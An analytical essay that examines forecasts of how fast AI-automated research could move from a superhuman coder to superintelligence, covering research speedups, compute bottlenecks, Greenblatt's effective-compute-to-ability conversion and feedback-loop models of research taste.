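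The assumption of fixed hardware becomes unrealistic when the distance between milestones is very long, even if it is finite. If a step took several years despite the help of AI, the company would buy more chips in the meantime. An estimate of 380 human-only years is therefore best read as a sign that better software might not be enough to reach the milestone quickly, and that the next advance might depend on how fast the company could add hardware.

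## How much each milestone speeds up research, and the calendar time that follows

To turn human-only research years into calendar time, a forecaster has to estimate how much faster research goes with AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a research speedup for each of their four milestones:

| Milestone | Research speedup | Time to make a year of human-only progress | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 | 10 weeks | Breakdown of the ways faster coding helps |
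| SAR | 25 | 2 weeks | Surveys of researchers |
| SIAR | 250 | 35 hours | SAR's speedup, times 10 for better research taste |
| ASI | 2,000 | 4 hours | SIAR's speedup, times 8 |

The speedup is how many times faster a company makes research progress when its staff use its newest AI than when they can use only AI made in 2024 or earlier. The company has the same chips and human staff in both cases, and it may not add more than about 1 percent to its computing power in either. If it would need 25 weeks with the older AI to make as much progress as it makes in one week with the newest, the speedup is 25.

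These speedups apply only to software progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of recent AI progress to growth in training compute. If AI made software progress 25 times as fast while training compute kept growing at its usual pace, overall AI progress would be only about 13 times as fast.

### Faster coding on the same chips

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast. Research as a whole would speed up much less, because people would still have to wait for experiments, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The main benefit would be better use of the company's chips.

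For example, a company might divide its chips among five teams. If it gave them all to its best team, that team would have five times as many chips but might work only 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team could start its next experiment as soon as the last one finished and work nearly five times as fast. The company could then use all its chips for whichever project mattered most at the time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast.

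They also include smaller gains from running experiments at a smaller scale, catching bugs, stopping failed runs early and testing more in each experiment, and a small reduction for the lack of diversity among copies. Multiplying these factors gives 5.8, which they round down to 5.

On AXRP, Lifland said that in his group's later model even unlimited coding labor would speed up software progress only about 15 times.

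### Three estimates for a superhuman AI researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland first tried the same kind of breakdown for the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They multiplied the coder's speedup of 5 by further gains from better experiments and better research taste, and got 417, with a 90 percent interval from 130 to 1,900. They thought this was too high and set it aside.

Interviews with AI researchers suggest why such breakdowns come out high. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of every employee, each working 30 times as fast. One of them estimated that experiments would go at least twice as fast without bugs, at least twice as fast with better design, and 10 times as fast if they were as small as possible. The same researcher thought better use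 of resources would make whole projects at least 10 times as fast. These gains multiply to at least 400, but the researcher estimated that AI progress overall would be only 20 times as fast as it is now.

The gains from stopping bad experiments early and from running smaller experiments probably overlap. If a company stops a bad experiment after an hour, making that experiment smaller saves little more computation. Multiplying the two gains therefore counts some of the savings twice.

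This problem also affects the superhuman coder, whose speedup of 5 comes from the same method. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's calculation, the interviewees' separate gains typically multiply to 14, while their direct answers average about 5. If the coder's breakdown is too high by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale, its result of 5.8 should be about 3. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention the implausible SAR result as a reason to lower their estimate for the coder, but they also note that they left out the coder's help with choosing experiments, which would speed up research somewhat.

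Their second estimate for a SAR starts from an ordinary company and changes it one step at a time:

| Change | Effect on the pace of research | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 times | Polls about compute |
| There are 30 times as many researchers | 3 times | Judgment |
| Everyone is as good as the best researcher | 2.5 times | Survey of eight friends |
| The researchers are less diverse | About half | "Wild" guess |
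| All four | 26 times (90 percent interval: 8 to 139) | |

The speedup of 7 accounts for the smaller amount of compute available for each hour of work. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would leave them working at 60 percent of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because researchers at leading companies depend more on large experiments. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22 percent, but their formula gives 26 percent, which would make the speedup about 8. The choice of 40 percent matters more, since using the poll's 60 percent would give a speedup of 14.

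The 2.5 is the square root of 6.25, the survey's ratio between a company of top researchers and a company of median ones. A real company has both, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it's already halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale.

For the third estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the interviewees' direct answers about the overall pace of progress, which were 1.5, 3, 3.3, 10 and 20 times the current pace, with a geometric mean of 5. They doubled this to get the effect on software alone, then multiplied by 2.5 because every SAR is as good as the best researcher. The result was 24.

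The second and third estimates, 26 and 24, are less consistent than they look. Both include the same factor of 2.5, but only the second accounts for a loss of diversity. For the scenario in the interviews, with 30 fast copies of each employee, the second method gives 7 × 3 = 21 and the third gives 10. If the third also accounted for lost diversity, its estimate for a SAR would fall to about 12. The surveys therefore fit a speedup of 12 about as well as one of 25, and they had very few respondents.

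### Speedups above the human range

The speedup of 250 for a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is an extrapolation, because nobody has surveyed researchers about colleagues far better than any who exist. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a SIAR's tenfold advantage in research taste over a SAR makes research 10 times as fast on the same chips. For artificial superintelligence (ASI), they multiply the speedup by 8, rather than the 18 or so that the same pattern would give, because they expect returns to diminish.

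### The calendar time for each step

The company's AI improves on the way to the next milestone, which should make research faster, so dividing the human-only years by a single speedup would be too simple.

Kokotajlo and Lifland use a simulation in which the speedup rises exponentially from its value at one milestone to its value at the next. The calculation can be reconstructed as a formula. Let H be the human-only years for the step, a the speedup at the start and b the speedup at the end:

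1. When the company has done a share x of the research, the speedup is a × (b/a)^x.
2. A small share of the research, dx, would take humans H × dx years. With AI, it takes that time divided by the current speedup.
3. Adding up all the shares from x = 0 to x = 1 gives the calendar time:

T = (H/a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

From SAR to SIAR, H is 19 years, a is 25 and b is 250. H/a is then 0.76 years, 1 − a/b is 0.9, and ln(b/a) is 2.3, so T is 0.30 years, or a little under four months. The formula reproduces the published medians for all three steps:

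| Step | Human-only years | Speedup | Formula | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR | 3.4 | 5 to 25 | 0.34 years | 0.3 years |
| SAR to SIAR | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| SIAR to ASI | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

These medians add up to about 10 months, but the forecast's median for the whole period, from March 2027 to April 2028, is 13 months. The median total can be longer than the sum of the medians when each step has a small chance of taking very long.

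Kokotajlo and Lifland give an 80 percent interval of 0.04 to 56 years for the step from SAR to SIAR, but the 56 is probably a misprint. With the formula, their lower estimate of 2.3 human-only years gives the stated lower end, but their upper estimate of 380 gives 5.9 calendar years. Their summary table puts the late end of the interval for SIAR in 2034, which also fits about 6 years much better than 56.

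The speedup at the start of a step affects how long the step takes more than the speedup at the end does, because the company does the early work at the slowest pace. Between SAR and SIAR, the first half of the research takes about three quarters of the time. If the speedup stayed at 25 rather than rising to 250, the step would take nine months instead of four, which is still fast.

Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't have time to include uncertainty about the speedups in the simulation, so their intervals for calendar time are too narrow. Their 90 percent interval for a SAR's speedup runs from 8 to 139. If a SIAR's speedup is always 10 times as large, 19 human-only years take 11 months at the low end of the speedup interval and less than three weeks at the high end.

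The three FutureSearch forecasters gave a median of one calendar year for this step, although they thought it would take humans only 11.5 years. The ratio of the two medians gives a crude estimate of the average speedup, about 12, compared with the 64 implied by Kokotajlo and Lifland's numbers. The FutureSearch forecasters expected an easier step and much less help from AI than Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

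### Amdahl's law

Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If AI can't speed up a task that takes 10 percent of researchers' time, research can't go more than 10 times as fast, even if everything else takes no time. For a 250-fold speedup, such tasks could take up at most 0.4 percent of researchers' time, and for a 2,000-fold speedup, at most 0.05 percent.

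In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman argues that the forecast's speedups leave no room for even small delays, and he calls a 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection". Companies have to collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that slow tasks don't put a fixed limit on progress, because a company can get more out of each one. Suppose a company runs one experiment at a time, each takes a week even with AI's help, and 1 in 20 leads to an improvement. The company makes one improvement every 20 weeks on average. If AI chooses experiments so well that 1 in 4 succeeds, the company makes one every 4 weeks, five times as often.

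This answers the simple version of the objection, but the example also shows how much better an AI's choice of experiments would have to be for the forecast to hold. An AI that never picked an experiment that failed would make progress only 20 times as fast. For it to progress 250 times as fast, each of its successes would also have to be worth more than 12 ordinary ones.

Newman doubts that choosing better experiments can make up for every slow task, since progress isn't just the number of experiments multiplied by their quality. He also expects AI to learn to choose experiments well only after it has learned to carry them out. That is a good reason not to count on better choices from a superhuman coder, but Kokotajlo and Lifland already assumed that the coder mostly just codes when they estimated a speedup of 5.

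In the follow-up *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew much of the objection. Greenblatt had pointed out that a SAR must by definition be better than human researchers even at the task that would otherwise be the bottleneck. A SAR also works 30 times as fast, so the tasks that depend on human labor speed up too.

Newman concluded that a SAR might be further away than he had thought, because it needs a wide range of skills. Slow tasks would then add to the human-only years instead of lowering the speedup. Doubling the human-only years from 4 to 8 would add about five months to the time between the superhuman coder and the SAR.

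### Whether better choices can make up for a lack of chips

A SAR's experiments don't run faster just because it is defined as good at everything. On fixed hardware, a speedup of 250 means that each hour of computation must produce 250 times as much software progress as it would with humans alone. At that pace, a company would have to make about 21 years' worth of human progress during a month-long training run, which is possible only if most improvements don't depend on finishing such a run. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's scenario, after the superhuman coder arrives, the company mostly continues training its existing models instead of retraining from scratch.

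Most of Forethought's interviewees thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit on progress. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Another warned that small experiments can mislead, because some methods work only at scale. For example, training with human feedback improves GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2. A researcher who tested that idea only on small models could discard it. Better taste would help only if it let the researcher predict results at a larger scale.

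The interviewees disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought many people are already good at it and that noisy results limit how good anyone can become. Another thought a few experiments are probably worth far more than the rest, in which case an AI that could pick them out would gain a lot.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate from company data how well research labor can replace compute. In their baseline model, labor replaces compute easily, so AI research could keep accelerating on fixed hardware. In a version that accounts for the growing size of experiments near the scale of the largest models, labor can hardly replace compute at all. Their data on compute and wages are limited, and which result holds depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

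Inputs other than experiments could also run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates compute for experiments from compute for running AI researchers and for training new models, and treats data as another input. An interviewee said real-world data is already the main constraint in robotics. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect synthetic data to ease data shortages, which seems more plausible for coding than for controlling a fusion reactor.

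A commenter on Newman's follow-up defended large speedups by imagining a company with as many chips as OpenAI but only 300 employees, all mediocre and thinking 100 times slower than normal. The commenter argued that this company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI, and that if worse and slower researchers make such a difference, better and faster ones should too.

The comparison isn't quite symmetrical, because the slow company would have more chips than its staff could use, while researchers at real companies already want more chips than they have. Going from the slow company to a real one removes a shortage of labor, and going further makes the shortage of chips worse. Still, the thought experiment makes it unlikely that today's researchers are at exactly the point where better ones stop helping. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that companies pay their top researchers very well,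 which would make little sense if only chips mattered. But high pay is evidence only about the best humans, and doesn't show how much an AI with 10 times their taste would help.

A limit on the speedup would affect the upper milestones most. In Forethought's formula for labor and compute, the ceiling of about 30 at ρ = −0.2 falls to about 6 at ρ = −0.4. Using those ceilings in place of any higher speedups, with the human-only years unchanged, gives these times:

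| Highest possible speedup | SC to SAR | SAR to SIAR | SIAR to ASI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000, as in the forecast | 4 months | 4 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| 30 | 4 months | 8 months | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 7 months | 3.2 years | 16 years | 20 years |

The longer times are overestimates, because a company would buy more chips over several years. Even with a ceiling of 6, a superhuman coder in March 2027 would lead to a SAR by the end of that year. With a ceiling of 30, a SIAR would follow in 2028, but ASI would not arrive until 2031 unless the company added hardware.

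## What ten times more effective compute buys above the human range

Human-only research years measure how much work separates two milestones, but not what an AI could do if progress stopped between or beyond them. Ryan Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research tries to work this out by converting effective compute into ability. It estimates what a company would gain from each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute after AI had fully automated its research. The conversion doesn't assume more chips, so the gains would come from better software.

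Greenblatt's median estimate is that AI would add about 6 OOMs in the first year if the company went as fast as possible. That is about five years of progress at his estimate of the ordinary rate. Both the 6 OOMs and the conversion to years are rough guesses, and he describes the essay as more speculative than his usual work.

### Copies, speed and ability

A company can use better algorithms to run more copies of its AI, run them faster, or make them smarter. Greenblatt suggests one combination that each OOM might buy:

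- 3 times as many copies
- 1.25 times the speed
- a 20-fold better rank among human professionals

Other combinations are possible. He doesn't put everything into ability because some work benefits from many workers. A company that wants to train several generations of AI in one year also needs short training runs, which favor smaller and faster models.

If each OOM of effective compute improves rank 20-fold, an AI that equaled the 1,000th-best software engineer would equal the 50th-best after one OOM and the second- or third-best after two. A third OOM would take it past everyone. Greenblatt extends the scale by imagining more Earths, so that an AI ten times better in rank than the best human equals the best person across ten Earths. After the third OOM, the AI in this example would match the best engineer across eight Earths.

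His six-OOM case starts from the workforce he expects at full automation:

| | At full automation | Gain from 6 OOMs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 3⁶ = 729, rounded to 1,000 | 20 million |
| Speed | 50 times human | 1.25⁶ = 3.8, rounded to 4 | 200 times human |
| Rank in AI research | 10th best | 20⁶ = 64 million, rounded to 100 million | Best of 10 million Earths |
| Rank in similar professions | 100th best | The same | Best of 1 million Earths |

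The AI workforce would do as much work as 4 billion people at normal speed, up from 1 million people one year earlier. Greenblatt rounds every gain up, and without rounding the total is about 2.8 billion. Either number is comparable to the human population, and each worker would be better than any human. He gives such a workforce about a 50 percent chance of making, within a year, technological progress as transformative as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom).

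### Rank and standard deviations

Greenblatt prefers another version of the conversion, in which each OOM adds about 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of ability instead of improving rank 20-fold. Six OOMs add 7.2 SDs. He assumes the AI starts 0.5 SDs below the best human in AI research and 1 SD below the best in other research fields, so it ends 6.7 SDs above the best human in AI research and 6.2 SDs above the best in other fields.

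The two versions differ in how quickly people as good as the AI become rare. Let E be the effective compute in OOMs and a be a constant. The share of people who are better than the AI is roughly

- 10^(−aE) in the rank version
- 10^(−(aE)²) in the SD version

Suppose one person in a thousand is better than the AI. If E doubles, the rank version lowers that to one in a million, while the SD version lowers it to one in a trillion. The SD version lowers it more because each further SD on a bell curve excludes a larger proportion of the people who remain.

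The effect is modest within the human range and enormous above it:

| AI's starting level | Improvement in rank from 1.2 SDs | Improvement in the rank version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 SDs above the median | 19-fold | 20-fold |
| 3 SDs | 100-fold | 20-fold |
| 5 SDs, about the best of 2 million people | 1,000-fold | 20-fold |
| 10 SDs | 370,000-fold | 20-fold |

The SD and rank versions therefore agree for an AI at about the level of the top 7 percent of a profession, and they remain fairly close for one that is slightly better. For an AI equal to the best person, the SD version is much more optimistic. Greenblatt suspects it is too optimistic at that level, because AI has historically taken longer to pass through the top of the human range than the SD version implies. He thinks the rank version may be more accurate there but is too slow above it.

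He argues from the board game Go. He guesses that the best Go program developers could now train with 10²⁵ operations would be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute beyond the point at which programs first beat the best human. He expects it to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. In the rank version, a program needs about 7 OOMs to get that far ahead, which is near the top of his range. In the SD version, it needs about 2.5 OOMs if the field has 2 million players.

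The example favors the SD version only moderately, because a program 7 or 8 OOMs past the best human would fit either version. Greenblatt also makes a stronger claim, that there may be no number of Earths that would produce a person who could beat the program, which neither version can represent if the Earths are taken literally. He guesses that human variation reaches its limits at around 7 to 9 SDs above the median, while six OOMs would put an AI at 11 SDs or more in a field of 2 million. He therefore treats SDs as a measure of whatever underlying quality makes some people better than others, and assumes that AI can have more of it than a human brain could.

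Being 6 SDs better than the best human also doesn't guarantee much better results. Greenblatt expects returns to diminish quickly in some fields. In AI research, the best people at a company accomplish far more than the median person there, so he expects further gains at first. He acknowledges that these gains could shrink soon after AI passes the human range.

### Where the 1.2 comes from

The estimate draws on language models, game-playing AI and human brains, and they give very different answers.

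The first comparison is between two OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on exams that people also take. Greenblatt converted each model's percentile into SDs and took the difference:

| Exam | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 1.2 SDs |
| SAT reading and math (college admission) | 0.5 SDs |
| GRE quantitative (graduate school admission) | 1.0 SDs |
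| GRE verbal | 1.4 SDs |
| AP calculus (advanced high school course) | 1.9 SDs |

The average is 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. The compute gap is a guess based partly on the prices OpenAI charged. GPT-4 also scored close to the maximum on the verbal GRE, so that exam may understate its lead. An SD among SAT takers also differs from an SD among professional researchers. Greenblatt acknowledges this mismatch but doesn't expect it to matter much compared with the other errors.

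OpenAI's first reasoning models provide a second comparison. Performance rose by about 1 SD from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, on both Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and AIME, an American mathematics contest. OpenAI said o3 used 10 times as much compute as o1, while Greenblatt finds a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 only plausible. Unlike the OOM in the first comparison, this one counts compute for reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores. If developers had scaled up pretraining and reinforcement learning together, the gain per OOM might have been larger.

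Brain size gives a much higher figure. An increase of one SD in brain size is about 12 percent of volume and is associated with about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A brain ten times as large would be about 20 SDs larger, which corresponds to 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ. If training compute rises in proportion to brain size, that is 6 SDs per OOM. But developers who make a model 10 times as large normally also train it on about 10 times as much data, which takes 100 times the compute and lowers the figure to 3 SDs per OOM.

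Most people's brains are within 2 or 3 SDs of the average size, so this method extends a weak correlation far beyond the range of people it is based on. Some of the correlation may also have other causes, such as aging, which both shrinks the brain and lowers IQ scores. Greenblatt gives the result little weight, though he says it raises his estimate somewhat.

The last piece of evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, its rating rose from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt counts this as 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM. But progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, and a larger version needed more compute to reach the same ratings. He therefore gives a range of 2 to 4 SDs per OOM, and thinks the figure might be nearer 1 if the program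 couldn't search through possible moves while playing.

Greenblatt's estimate of 1.2 is close to the figures from language models, which seems right because forecasters expect these models to automate AI research. But those figures come from models well within the human range, and he applies his estimate to AI far above it. Only the Go evidence reaches the level of the best human, and Go is a game with clear rules and a winner.

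The question is hard to answer using newer models. AI now gets perfect scores in contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, so human percentiles no longer show how much one model has improved on another. Developers increasingly compare models on indexes that combine many benchmarks, but a point on such an index doesn't correspond to a fixed number of human standard deviations.

### Whether six OOMs would produce a SIAR

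A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) must exceed the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and median human researchers. Whether 6.7 standard deviations is enough depends on which group's median is used to measure that gap.

Greenblatt places an AI company's best few researchers about 4.5 SDs above the median of a field of 2 million people, and the company's median employee about 1.5 SDs above it. The gap within the company is then 3 SDs, so an AI 6.7 SDs above the best researcher is ahead by 2.2 gaps, which is enough to be a SIAR. If the gap is instead measured from the field's median to its best member, it is 5 SDs, and the same AI is only 1.3 gaps above the best researcher. It would then need about 8.8 OOMs of effective compute to be a SIAR, compared with 5.4 OOMs using the gap within the company.

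Both AI Futures Project definitions of SIAR use the company's researchers, so on Greenblatt's median numbers the AI passes. It also has far more copies and speed than the 2025 definition requires. But it passes on quality by a small margin, and modest changes to the conversion rate can reverse the result:

| SDs per OOM | SDs above the best researcher after 6 OOMs | Gaps, one company | Gaps, field of 2 million |
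|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 1.2 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 23.5 | 7.8 | 4.7 |

The AI falls short of SIAR by either standard at the lowest rate, which is the bottom of the range from the human exams, but it meets both standards at the rates estimated from brain size and Go.

Greenblatt also offers a method that avoids the conversion. Suppose AI takes two years to cross the gap between the company's median employee and its best few researchers, and then makes five years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. In that year it would advance by 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5 such gaps, which is more than enough for a SIAR.

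That calculation has to account for AI already speeding up research while it passes through the human range. In another of his examples, AI crosses the gap during 2027, but progress that year is three times as fast as normal. The gap is then worth three years of ordinary progress, so another five years' worth adds only 1.7 gaps. Forecasters have to guess how long the crossing will take for now, but this method may become the better one once AI has crossed the gap and they can measure the time it took.

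### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden use Greenblatt's conversion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their example, a company begins with 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. A millionfold increase in effective compute turns them into 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a human. Each one surpasses the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top and median experts.

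The threefold figure is about right if the median expert ranks about 1,000th in the world. The gap between the top expert and the median is then three factors of ten in rank, and Greenblatt's six OOMs correspond to about eight factors of ten, or 2.7 gaps. In Greenblatt's own example, however, the median employee is 1.5 SDs above the middle of a field of 2 million, and so ranks about 130,000th. The gap is then about five factors of ten, and the same six OOMs correspond to only 1.6 gaps.

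To estimate how much progress a company would make, Davidson and Houlden simulate AI research on fixed hardware. They begin when the company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. Three inputs largely determine the result:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speedup of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
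| Distance to the limits of software | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |

The median speedup estimate of 8 is lower than most of the evidence behind it suggests. Surveys of researchers gave 10, 21 or 28, depending on the question and the method, and a simple economic model gave 15. The estimate was set lower because weaker AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

For r, they started with Epoch's estimate for computer vision, in which efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the research workforce. They doubled this to 2.8 because efficient training also makes AI more capable, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main stage of training. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers have partly relied on each new scale of hardware to make new discoveries easy. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2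 because returns worsen as software improves. The result is close to the original 1.4 only because large upward and downward adjustments nearly cancel. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, so whether the median case is an explosion depends on these judgments.

The distance to the limits of software is the least certain input. One estimate starts from a guess that the first AI to automate research would need 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more training compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. The next step is to estimate how far learning could improve on the brain. The largest gain comes from data, because by the standards of language models a brain has far too little experience for its number of connections. More data might improve learning by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better data, better algorithms and direct communication between AIs add more. Together these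 gains come to 4 to 14 OOMs, but the estimate lowers the upper figure to 10 in case some gains were counted twice. For comparison, the largest gain found in the historical data was about 2 OOMs over three years, for training a model as good as GPT-2.

In the simulation, each doubling of software takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. The new term, p, accounts for the limited value of adding more researchers in parallel, and its median is 0.3. With r at 1.2, each doubling takes 97 percent as long as the last, whereas it would take 89 percent as long if p were 1. The simulation also lowers r a little after every doubling, until it reaches zero at the limits of software.

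With every input at its median, these equations give about 26 doublings of software in the first year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software normally doubles every three months, so this is 6.5 years of software progress. They attribute half of all AI progress to software, so this is equivalent to a little over three years of overall progress. Most of the extra progress comes from the initial eightfold speedup rather than from acceleration, because the pace rises by only about 16 percent over the first three months and then begins to fall.

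The full simulation varies the inputs and gives these probabilities:

| Progress at recent rates | Within 1 year | Within 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The example with 30 million superintelligent researchers takes six years of progress, so it exceeds this forecast's median result for one year. With the median run's 3.25 OOMs, Greenblatt's conversion turns the 30,000 AIs into about a million, at roughly 60 times human speed and 1.4 gaps above the top expert. They would not be SIARs. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median scenario at about 20 percent. The simulation leaves out hardware growth, which would speed up progress.

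### Whether an OOM always buys the same thing

The conversion treats every OOM of effective compute as interchangeable, but some software improvements are worth more at larger scales. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. With 10¹⁵ operations of training, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, or 0.8 OOMs. With 30 times as much training, it was 26 times as efficient, or 1.4 OOMs. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times, or 4.3 OOMs, but that is five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments.

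If much of past software progress came from using a few such designs at ever larger scales, a company with fixed hardware couldn't repeat it. Partly for this reason, the essay puts the chance of 5 OOMs of software progress in a year at only about 15 percent, while Greenblatt's median is 6. The essay also suggests that better data may explain much of past progress, and a company might be able to keep improving its data without more chips.

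Other improvements reduce the compute AI needs without making the best AI any better. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. That is usually measured as a gain of about 1.5 OOMs, which Greenblatt's conversion would translate into 1.8 SDs of extra ability, even though the smaller model was slightly worse than the larger one. A company could use such gains to run many more copies without getting any closer to a SIAR.

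A new paradigm could cause the opposite error. Suppose researchers invented a training method that gained as much from one OOM of compute as current methods gain from six. If current methods could never match the new AI, its effective compute in old units would be infinite, and the rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM would be useless. Davidson and Houlden don't model this possibility. They think 30 years of progress in one year would take either 30 OOMs of efficiency gains or a major paradigm shift, and consider the shift more likely.

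Reasoning models are a mild, real example. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a shared measure of AI progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for tracking how well a model predicts text, which developers express as perplexity or pretraining loss. Lower loss means better prediction. Anthropic's chief science officer replied that this misses part of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figures, which appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news article, show how much difference that makes:

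| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

By loss, GPT-4.5 was the most advanced of the four models and o1 was no better than GPT-4o, but o3 was well ahead on the index. A forecaster who measured effective compute only by pretraining would have missed almost all the gains from reasoning.

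GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o through better pretraining, and o3 scored 22 points higher. If scores kept rising at the same rate as loss fell, pretraining alone would have needed about twice the drop in loss to match o3. Older methods could perhaps have reached o3's score with much more compute, so the equivalent gain in effective compute is large but finite. Nobody knows whether the same would be true of methods that AI researchers might invent.

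Both forecasts measure progress against the ordinary pace, which has also changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss on OpenAI's test data has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute, better software or both could explain this, so the faster fall doesn't show that effective compute is growing seven times as fast. But the size of a "year of AI progress" now depends on which years are the baseline. Davidson and Houlden's initial speedup is relative to 2020–2024, so some of the acceleration they forecast may already have happened by the time AI fully automates research.

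## Deriving the gaps from how fast AI research taste improves

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model simulates a feedback loop instead of using human-only research years. In this loop, better software improves AI's research taste, which speeds up further software improvements. The model treats the gap between two milestones as a difference in taste and simulates how long the loop takes to close it.

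Forecasters still have to guess the inputs, but these are quantities that someone could measure before takeoff, such as how much AI's research taste improves when effective compute grows tenfold.

### The feedback loop in equations

The same equations apply before and after AI automates coding. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. **E = C × S.** Effective compute (E) is training compute (C) times software efficiency (S).
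2. **T = A × E^m.** AI's research taste (T) rises with effective compute. The exponent m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of E, and A is a constant that sets the starting level.
3. **X = (αK^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α)L^(0.5ρ))^(1/ρ).** Experiment throughput (X) depends on the compute for experiments (K) and on coding labor from humans and AI (L). The weight α (alpha) is between 0 and 1, and ρ, about −0.155, measures how badly labor and compute replace each other.
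4. **R = T × X.** Research effort (R) is taste times throughput, so doubling taste is worth as much as doubling throughput.
5. **dS/dt = S^(1 − β) × R.** Research effort raises software efficiency over time (t), and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

The exponent 0.5 in the third equation is the square-root penalty on parallel coding. The exponent 0.65 is a milder penalty on experiment compute, so ten times as much compute counts as only about 4.5 times as much.

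Before AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), human taste matters too. In the model, AI replaces every researcher whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average across all its research positions. Lifland originally estimated that the top researcher has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. Under that estimate, an AI with median taste raises the company's average by only about 12 percent, an AI one standard deviation (SD) above the median raises it by 46 percent, and an AI equal to the top researcher more than triples it. AI's taste could therefore improve for a long time before it sped up research much.

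METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the same law for software but has no term for taste. In this model, AI helps only by taking over tasks, which lets human researchers concentrate on the rest. Once AI has automated 90 percent of the tasks, for example, each remaining task gets ten times as much human labor. This mechanism can't explain progress after AI has taken over every task, which is when the last part of the AI Futures Model's takeoff begins.

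### When better taste alone speeds up progress

Suppose a company has fully automated its research, buys no more chips, and gains nothing further from better coding. Training compute and throughput then stay constant, and only software and taste change.

Dividing the fifth equation by S gives the growth rate of software, which is R/S^β. Research effort is proportional to taste, and taste is proportional to S^m, so

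growth rate of software ∝ S^(m − β)

Software grows faster as it improves if m is greater than β, and more slowly if m is smaller. The AI Futures Project calls the accelerating case a taste-only singularity, although the model has an upper limit on taste that would eventually stop the acceleration.

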